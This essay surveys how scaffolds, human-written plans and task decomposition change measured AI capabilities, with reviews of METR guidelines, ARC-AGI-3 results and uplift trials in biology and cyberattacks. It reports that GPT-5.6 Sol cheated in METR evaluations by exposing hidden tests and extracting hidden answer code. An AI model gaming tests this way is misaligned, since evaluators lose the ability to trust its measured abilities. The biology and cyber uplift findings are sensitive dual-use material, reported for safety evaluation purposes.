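In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues had already supplied a plan for a harder kind of task, using puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Reasoning models solved small stacks and failed completely on larger ones. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models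 still failed at about the same size. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus, objected that such tests don't separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to type out a long answer. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though Lawsen ran too few trials to be sure of the rate. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing, another of the puzzles, included versions with no solution, which Shojaee and colleagues had scored as failures.

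The River Crossing mistake doesn't affect the experiment with the supplied method, which used the other two puzzles. Output limits explain only part of that experiment's results. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for about 12 disks, but most failed before nine. Checker Jumping needs far fewer moves, 120 for ten checkers of each colour. The models probably knew the method, or could follow a description of it, but made mistakes when they had to work through many steps without running a program. A model that is allowed to write and run a program can avoid that problem, so a test that forbids programs can badly understate what the model could do in practice.

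### One move at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also gave a model the method for the Tower of Hanoi and got a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and asked it for one move at a time. Each request contained the method, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and software put both into the next request.

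The software also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since those were more often wrong. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and only one wrong answer competes with it, requiring a lead of $k$ votes gives a chance of

$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}$$

of completing $s$ steps. A model that errs once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand errors in this puzzle without voting. With a lead of three votes, it has a 99.9% chance of making none.

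Shojaee's team and Meyerson's both told the model how to solve the puzzle, so the method can't account for the difference in their results. Models that aren't given a method usually suggest the one Meyerson's team used. Meyerson's team also decided what counted as a step, limited each request to what that step needed, and used voting to choose each move. So a model that fails when a tester gives it a written plan might still succeed when a person or a simple program feeds it the plan one step at a time.

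The errors were independent enough for voting to work, but not entirely independent, and one move took 18 rounds. On a harder puzzle, moves like that can stop a model altogether. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the method for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models almost never got most moves wrong, but they got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those voting selected the wrong move. OpenAI's o4-mini could not get beyond 11 checkers of each colour.

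o4-mini reached 13 when Pushkin and Abbé had it work out eight moves ahead at the points where its answers disagreed. The pieces had been too small, because a move that o4-mini usually got wrong in isolation was easier when it also had to work out what came next. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models got largely different moves wrong. Someone who combined two models might therefore get past steps at which either would fail alone, and a developer that tests only its own model would miss this.

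### Newer models on long tasks

Models have improved enormously since these experiments, but they are still less accurate on longer tasks. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and found that accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain size. They interpret these drops as a sign of brittle reasoning. For the Tower of Hanoi, at least, an abrupt drop doesn't show this, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that reasoned the same way at every size and got 99.9% of moves right would solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks 2% of the time.

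Later models show the decline on more realistic work. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as with only a few. The decline was much smaller when Astra worked inside OpenAI's coding software. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific investigations, a strong model solved most of the short ones but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while a reference solver solved 13. In trials with 12 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most two of eight investigations.

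*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments that a model has to pass in order. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, this left them with success rates of 47% and 16%. If a person could check each segment and let the model retry once after a failure, and the second try was independent of the first, Sonnet would finish about 92% of the time and GLM about 66%. The weaker model with this help would therefore do better than the stronger model alone.

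### Where small steps add up to the whole task

On a task like the Tower of Hanoi, a model that is good at single steps needs only a plan and software to run the steps to be nearly as good at the whole task. This works when someone can specify the steps in advance, each step requires little knowledge of the rest, and people or programs can compare or check the answers. The model must also be right more often than wrong on every step, or at least occasionally right on steps that someone can check. When a dangerous task meets these conditions and the plan is easy to get, a model's failure to do the whole task alone is weak evidence that it is below a threshold defined by what people can do with its help.

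Splitting a task can also take work away from the model. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, had nine models turn plain-language requests into edits of a 3D scene. The smallest model initially scored 27% overall and the best scored 89%. Gowda then moved the parts with a definite answer, such as finding which object a request refers to, into ordinary software, and the scores rose to 85% and 90%. The smallest model hadn't learned to find objects; the software now did that. The models still had to name unlabelled objects, and on that part the smallest scored 67% and the best 100%. The ability to edit scenes shouldn't be credited to the smallest model, though a user who had the software could edit scenes with it. The test covered one kind of work and 88 requests.

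A model's ability to do each small step matters much less when the hard part is working out how to divide the task, because the person who divides it has then done much of the task. Models can't always divide a task themselves. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked agents' plans and actions against exact rules and found little evidence that clever prompts or agent designs make models competent planners.

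The hard part of a task can also lie inside a single step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) had models choose a type of plan, then used software suited to that type to carry it out. Success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household chores, but only from 36% to 44% on repairing real software. One likely reason is that a chore consists of simple actions in the right order, whereas a repair usually depends on working out what is wrong with the code. The hardest exercise in Cybench, which no model solved even with guidance, also had its difficulty inside a step.

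A model's average pass rate across the steps of a task can hide a step it always fails. Suppose two models each pass an average of 95% of the steps in a twenty-step task. The first has a 95% chance of passing each step, so it finishes the task 36% of the time alone, and about 95% of the time if someone checks each step and allows one retry. The second always passes nineteen steps and always fails the twentieth, so it can't finish the task however many times it tries, unless someone else does that step.

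## Agent evaluations in which software or the model plans the steps

In most evaluations of AI agents, nobody hands the model its steps. The tester states the goal, and a scaffold keeps the model working until it finishes or runs out of budget. A typical scaffold repeats a short cycle:

1. The software sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with its next action, such as a command to run.
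3. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. If the record has grown too long for the model to read at once, the software shortens it.
5. The cycle starts again, unless the model has submitted an answer or used up its budget.

A model given the folder of holiday receipts might ask to open it, then read the group messages, then run a program to add up the amounts. The scaffold contains nothing about receipts or the two friends who left on the Wednesday, and the same software could be used to have the model repair a website. Once a programmer has written it, anyone can copy it. The friend's list of five steps is useful only for dividing shared expenses, and the friend had to understand how to do that to write the list.

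A scaffold may also prompt the model to break the task down, which AISI lists as an elicitation technique, but the model still has to work out the steps itself.

### The same model with a better memory

Puzzle games provide some of the clearest measurements of what a scaffold contributes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. Models are scored on how many actions they need compared with people.

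OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, though it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest parts. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and had the software summarise old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

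Neither setting contains information about a game, and both are standard in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding software. The official test therefore gave Sol less help than an ordinary customer gets. A safety test with the same fault would miss abilities that a threat actor could use without any skill in elicitation.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, found an even larger gap with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on unpublished games for its standard scaffold and for one adapted to OpenAI's models.

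| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning Astra did hardly mattered with the adapted scaffold, but a tester who chose low effort with the standard one would have thought Astra poor at games it could play almost perfectly. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard scaffold with no reasoning at all than at low effort, perhaps because it then put more of its thinking into its notes, which that scaffold keeps. The run at maximum effort cost $17,332 with the adapted scaffold and $26,098 with the standard one.

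*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted scaffold in November 2026. The model scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defends its standard scaffold by arguing that scores are comparable only if every company's model gets the same treatment. That is a good reason if the aim is to rank models. But a capability threshold concerns the most that one model can do, so the adapted score is the relevant one. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted scores.

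The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% depended on the adapted scaffold. Comparing that score with Sol's 7.8% therefore combines the effects of changing the model and changing the scaffold. On the standard scaffold, Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points higher than Sol, and switching to the adapted scaffold added the other 37.

Astra also did its own planning. Its notes on one game listed a series of moves in order, in a shorthand it had made up. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then one for combat and one for moving patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened. A person dividing up that game might well have chosen the same parts. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike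 most real-world work.

### Scaffolds with expertise built in

Some scaffolds contain more knowledge of the task than these. Suppose security experts write software that takes a model through a fixed series of stages for one class of attack. It gives the model the right tools at each stage, specifies which findings matter, and checks the model's work before moving on. The experts have never seen the particular target, so they haven't written a plan for it. But the code contains their division of the work, so the model doesn't have to come up with one. A novice who downloads the software benefits from that division without understanding it.

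One way to tell a scaffold from a plan, suggested earlier, is to run the software on an unrelated job. That test gives a mixed result here, because such software would help with every target of the right kind but with nothing else. Gowda's 3D-scene editor, which found objects for the models, is a harmless example.

Published scores seldom show how much of a scaffold's effect comes from expertise built into it. The scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting a set of software flaws from 5% to 71% may have worked because of better general tools, its developers' knowledge of such flaws, or both. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude's score on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game from 0.25% to 97.1%, according to Particle News, but one game can't show whether the software suits games in general. Strands Agents, which makes a general-purpose agent-building kit, reports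 a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 across all levels, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This looks more like a general effect, but the company is reporting on its own product, and the two scores may come from different sets of games.

Even a general scaffold doesn't help every model equally. A Princeton leaderboard lists new runs of the 40 hacking exercises that Zhang and colleagues collected in Cybench. The model o1-preview found four flags in the original unguided test and eight in Princeton's run, while Llama 3.1 405B went from three flags to none. These are single runs, so luck accounts for some of the difference, but a developer who saw only the original results would have ranked the two models much closer together than one who saw only Princeton's. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison of four scaffolds, gains also varied by model.

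### Which failures METR lets testers repair

A tester who may improve a scaffold without limit could end up writing the solution into it. METR's (2024) guidelines address this by having testers improve the model and its scaffold on practice tasks, then run them on separate test tasks. A hint that fits only one practice task won't help on the test tasks, so whatever still helps there must be fairly general.

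Some failures will remain, and METR sorts them into three kinds. The examples below apply its categories to the holiday receipts.

| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do about it on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to the model's ability, and the same fix works almost everywhere | The model adds up half the receipts and suggests that someone else do the rest | Repair it |
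| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix could cause trouble on other tasks | The model does long sums in its head when it could run a program | Repair it, or work on it beforehand with the practice tasks and let any remaining failures stand |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model overlooks that two friends left on the Wednesday | Let it stand |

METR considers a bad habit spurious only if an attentive person could notice and correct it without expertise or special knowledge of the task. Missing knowledge is spurious if a single piece of text, added to the instructions for every task, would solve the problem. "Check your answer before you submit it" would qualify, but METR explicitly counts the lack of hints like "Note who was there for each expense" as a real failure, because they help with only a few tasks. Under these rules, testers may give a model general advice about planning, but most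 task breakdowns supplied by a person don't count toward its score.

An expert's scaffold for one class of attack belongs in the middle row, because it works across that class of tasks but may be useless or harmful outside it. METR lets testers treat such a fix either way, which leaves a large gap in the rules if that class is the dangerous one.

The one kind of task-specific help METR allows is giving the agent information that it lacks but that the people whose times set the task's difficulty had. METR treats that difference as a fault in the task. For example, if the people timed on the receipts job had been on the holiday themselves, a tester could fairly tell the model who left early.

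Testers can repair a spurious failure by fixing its cause and starting again, by correcting it and letting the model continue, or by counting the whole run as a success. The last option is by far the most generous. If a model stops after the second of ten stages to wait for somebody's approval, which METR classes as a spurious failure, a tester can give the approval and see how the model does on the other eight stages. Counting the run as a success would instead credit the model with those eight stages, even though it never attempted them.

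METR calls its guidelines informed guesses. When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or checked by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct. To guard against abuse, it suggests having an outsider read the records of failed runs and check how testers classified them. It also suggests that testers declare they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, so that a second team can try to prove them wrong. Time is another difficulty. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, it could not confidently say what the model was unable to do, because small changes to the scaffold were still bringing large gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

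Human help counts differently if the model obtains it itself. METR's definition of autonomous risk includes AI systems that hire people or manipulate them into helping. A model that found an expert online and paid for a plan would still be acting autonomously, but the same plan from a tester would be outside help.

AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments covers fixing egregious failures and keeping answers from leaking into the set-up. AISI also compares what different threat actors could get from a model, so one model can have several relevant levels of ability. METR's procedure, by contrast, is meant to produce a single score.

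### How long a human plan stays necessary

AISI also thinks that elicitation experiments could help with forecasting, because what a model achieves today with a lot of effort may indicate what later models will achieve with little. Results on ARC-AGI-3 offer some support. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol needed the better scaffold to reach 38.3%, but by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard one. The difference between the two scaffolds was 25 points for Sol, 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It had to shrink once the better scaffold had taken the score to 100%. The comparison is also limited because Sol's figures come from the public games and Astra's from the unpublished ones, and because the better scaffold supplied memory rather than steps.

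METR's time horizons cover many more models and a longer period. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One can write the curve as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 H-\log_2 t)}},$$

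where $t$ is the time that a person needs, $H$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = H$ the chance of success is one half. If $\beta$ is 1, it is 27% for a task twice as long and 73% for one half as long.

Success here means that the model completes the task without human help. The model gets the task and a general scaffold, which was nearly the same for most models. The scale is based on how long the tasks take people who know the field but have no special knowledge of the task.

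According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It was around five hours at the start of 2026, with Claude Opus 4.5, and soon rose to around twelve with Opus 4.6. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

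These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a human plan stays useful. Suppose that a person divides a task into $k$ equal pieces, each about as long as a model can manage. To do the whole task equally well alone, a model needs a horizon $k$ times as long. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, that takes

$$T = D \log_2 k$$

months. For a task in five pieces, the wait is about 8 months at the recent pace and 16 at the older one. For twenty pieces it is about 16 or 30 months. The year or so between OpenAI's simulated networks, where its models needed part of the code, and the first unassisted successes on AISI's practice networks falls within this range, though the networks were different.

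The horizons are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warns against taking the central figure literally, because the test contained few very long tasks and the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR had timed people doing the work for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the other times were estimates.

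A model may also get help that no tester meant to give. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. On one task, Sol put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Someone who counted those runs as successes would conclude that Sol could do the tasks unassisted, when it had found the answers. However, a security evaluator might be worried about exactly this ability to get hidden information.

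The estimate of $T$ also assumes that a whole task is harder than its pieces only because it is longer. If the hard part is deciding what the pieces should be, a longer horizon on well-defined tasks may not help much. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects these weak results with training, which works best where a computer can check the answer.

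Designing an evaluation largely means deciding what to measure and how to break it down into tasks, so it is close to a human planner's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on its own tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees. People may therefore have to keep breaking down open-ended research for some time after they have stopped doing so for programming. Finding and exploiting software flaws is closer to programming than to open-ended research, because an attack in a test either works or doesn't.

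Agents are also getting better at research tasks, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The estimate doesn't show how many of the rest the agents would have completed if given a plan, or how much thought researchers had already put into dividing their work into tasks of that size.

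The same information is missing almost everywhere. METR's time horizons have no condition in which a person supplies the steps, and the Princeton leaderboard gives no guided score for any of the nine models it lists on Cybench. To measure how long assistance stays necessary, researchers would have to keep a fixed set of tasks, with one human-written plan for each, and run every new model with and without the plan on the same scaffold and budget. They could then record the delay between the first success with the plan and the first success without it. Some tasks would still need the plan when the study ended, and leaving them out would make the average delay look too short because they need human help the longest.

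## Uplift studies of people working with a model

Outside a test, the person who breaks down a task for a model is usually the one who wants it done, and may have little idea what the steps should be. Uplift studies measure what such people achieve. Researchers set a goal, give some participants a model, and leave everyone to break down the task as well as they can, so the result depends on the participants as well as the model.

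Most studies measure uplift as the difference in success rate between a group with the model and a group without it, because a person who repeats a task has already learned from the first attempt. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model helps people who have never baked to reconstruct an old cake recipe. They recruit 200 of them and toss a coin for each to decide who gets a model and a search engine and who gets only the search engine. If people chose their own group, the most enthusiastic might all choose the model, and the researchers would mistake the effect of enthusiasm for uplift. The coin toss makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. The group without the model, called the control group, gets a search engine so that the researchers don't count help available in an ordinary cookbook as uplift.

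### Differences and ratios

Many studies report the ratio of the two success rates instead of the difference. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, which lets researchers compare studies that measure success in different ways. But very different results can have the same ratio.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
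|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 90% | 60 points | 3 | 21 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0% | 1% | 1 point | infinite | infinite |

A ratio of 3 can mean two extra successes in a hundred attempts, if the success rate rises from 1% to 3%, or sixty, if it rises from 30% to 90%. The difference in success rates can also mislead, because a rise of two percentage points can hide a large increase in expected harm. Under the formula $N \times P \times h$, going from 1% to 3% triples expected harm if the number of attempts and the damage from each success stay the same. Neither measure shows whether a model would lead more people to try, because the researchers decide how many participants attempt the task.

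If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, even if only one person succeeds with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do before, and they would give it the closest scrutiny. In a small study, though, luck can easily produce an infinite ratio. If ten people in the control group each have a 10% chance of success, all ten will fail about 35% of the time.

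The odds ratio in the last column can also be misread. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. It is close to the ratio of the two groups' chances of success when success is rare, but much larger when success is common. A reader who takes "four times the odds" to mean "four times as many successes" may therefore overestimate the effect considerably.

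### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest published trial of novices in a real biology laboratory found no clear benefit from models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

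For each task, participants received a goal and a list of supplies, some of which they didn't need. They weren't taught any methods, so they had to find a plan online, get one from a model or think of one themselves. But the researchers had already divided the whole job into five tasks, and participants didn't have to combine the results at the end. The researchers had therefore done some of the breakdown for both groups, and the trial measured what models added to it.

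Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without models (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Models looked more useful on parts of the work. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead on 21. In an analysis chosen after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated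 that models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had less statistical power than its size suggests because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

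Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a model can hardly judge the state of a dish of cells without seeing it. However, heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Participants with and without models both said YouTube was their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

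How well a model could plan depended on the task. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, so the model broke down the job and the person carried out the steps. Another task required participants to analyse genetic sequences and choose materials, and the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

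*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 completed a common three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. An expert helped people in either group who got stuck, for example with the wording of another prompt. This may have hidden some uplift by helping people in the internet-only group succeed.

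In a preliminary round, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail what happens at each stage. Those records would show how a model helps, but a developer deciding about a threshold would still need to know whether a result of three out of five was due to chance.

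### Novices at a computer

Models helped novices much more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave participants questions and problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, typically did one longer coding or design task each, with or without models.

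After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The study describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. The gain is large by either measure, although the results on the written questions come from only ten people and depend on how they used the models.

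Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four tests for which the study has expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts averaged 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may be a little unfair to them.

The two trials used many of the same models, so newer technology can't explain why the results differ so much. A better explanation is that experts wrote the test questions. To write a precise technical question, an expert has to work out what a person needs to know at that point, which is a large part of breaking down the task. A novice can then paste the question into a model and copy the answer. In the laboratory, novices had only a goal, so they had to work out what to ask and might not notice a wrong answer. They then had to carry out the instructions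 by hand over many days without a serious mistake.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the laboratory trial and the computer tests. The trial's interval for the ratio has an upper limit of 2.62, so an increase as large as the one on the computer tests would have been surprising in the laboratory. A smaller benefit there is still quite possible.

The exception among the eight computer tests was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the problem, and they suspect that this took away most of what a model could have added. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some of the models had refused to help, so the result is weak evidence. It still illustrates how help given to both groups in an uplift study can reduce uplift if it replaces something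 the model would have provided.

### When the model does better alone

Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than with a novice, and Anthropic found something similar with trained biologists in April 2026. The biologists, who had PhDs but no experience of weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve of them wrote their plans with Claude Mythos Preview, and in five further runs the model wrote a plan by itself in a scaffold.

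| Test | Person with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen questions | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Molecular biology questions | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on difficult academic questions | 27.8% | 21.1% |
| Anthropic's virus plans (average critical errors) | 4.3 | 4.0 |

(For pathogen questions, the model's score is the average of several models. For Humanity's Last Exam, it is the score of the best one.)

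More than four in five of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, probably because most participants couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

On Humanity's Last Exam, people and models working together seem to have achieved more than either could alone. The researchers attribute this to conversation with a model, which they say is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. The higher score may therefore be partly due to the leak.

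In Anthropic's trial, a gap of 0.3 errors between groups of twelve and five could easily be chance. There is no sign that the biologists improved on the model's average. But the best plan came from a biologist and had only two critical errors, while the model's own plans had three to five. The best plan matters more than the average if the aim is to find the most that someone could get from a model.

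The trial also shows that uplift in a score can differ from uplift in success. Biologists using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a control group with only the internet, and they made fewer errors than biologists who had used two earlier Claude models. But every plan contained an error that would have ruined it, so the uplift was zero when measured by whether anyone produced a workable plan.

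### Attacks on practice systems

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable trial in computer security, which AISI commissioned from RAND, a research organisation. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people attempted three practice attacks, each made up of a chain of questions. Half had AI chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most estimates of uplift for completing a whole attack were statistically insignificant, and hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without a chatbot.

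Models helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with models had at least one request refused, and two in five of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial may therefore understate what the same people could do with a stolen or freely downloadable model of equal ability that lacked such safeguards.

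Aguirre and colleagues published their results on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, in a follow-up study titled *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running Claude as an agent, with the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while participants in the original trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a program got stuck.

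The follow-up changed the model and the software at the same time, so it can't show which of the two made the difference. In practical terms, a user who can install Claude Code no longer needs to break these attacks into steps. The first trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices can now do, although it was careful work and had only just come out. (One agent also saved time by building on progress that a different model had left behind on the target system. Testers who reuse a target without resetting it can give help by accident.)

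### Who gains more from a model

In RAND's trial, models raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with a model, and technical participants who finished did so 1.4 times faster. The speed differences were not statistically significant, and they are based only on people who finished, who may not be typical of either group.

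Results from a hacking competition were more mixed. Its organiser, the training company Hack The Box, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the overall solve rate was 3.2 times as high for teams with AI, but only 1.7 times as high among the top 5% of teams. Despite the title, the relative advantage in exercises solved was smaller among the best teams. Weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. According to Hack The Box, elite teams worked three to four times faster with AI, but the best team without it solved all 36 exercises, while the best team with it solved 32.

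The teams chose whether to use AI, so the comparison wasn't randomized, and teams that build their own AI agents may be more skilled or more determined than others. The ratio is smaller at the top partly because a team that already solves many exercises can't multiply its score by much.

In biology, Anthropic has tested whether a model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using models, and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one. If specialist knowledge made no difference, that would happen one time in five. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a repeat with five pairs, in which the specialists did slightly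 better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell whose plans were whose.

These exercises suggest that a model narrows the gap between specialists and other biologists, but they involved very few people, and they can't measure uplift because they had no control group. For the first exercise, the graders' informed guess was that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Other findings in the same documents suggest that expertise helps people use the models. In chemistry, Mythos 5 performed better for users who knew more science. Anthropic's science fellows, who tested Mythos 5.1, needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors. Several experts who had tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that people are also worst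 at spotting errors there.

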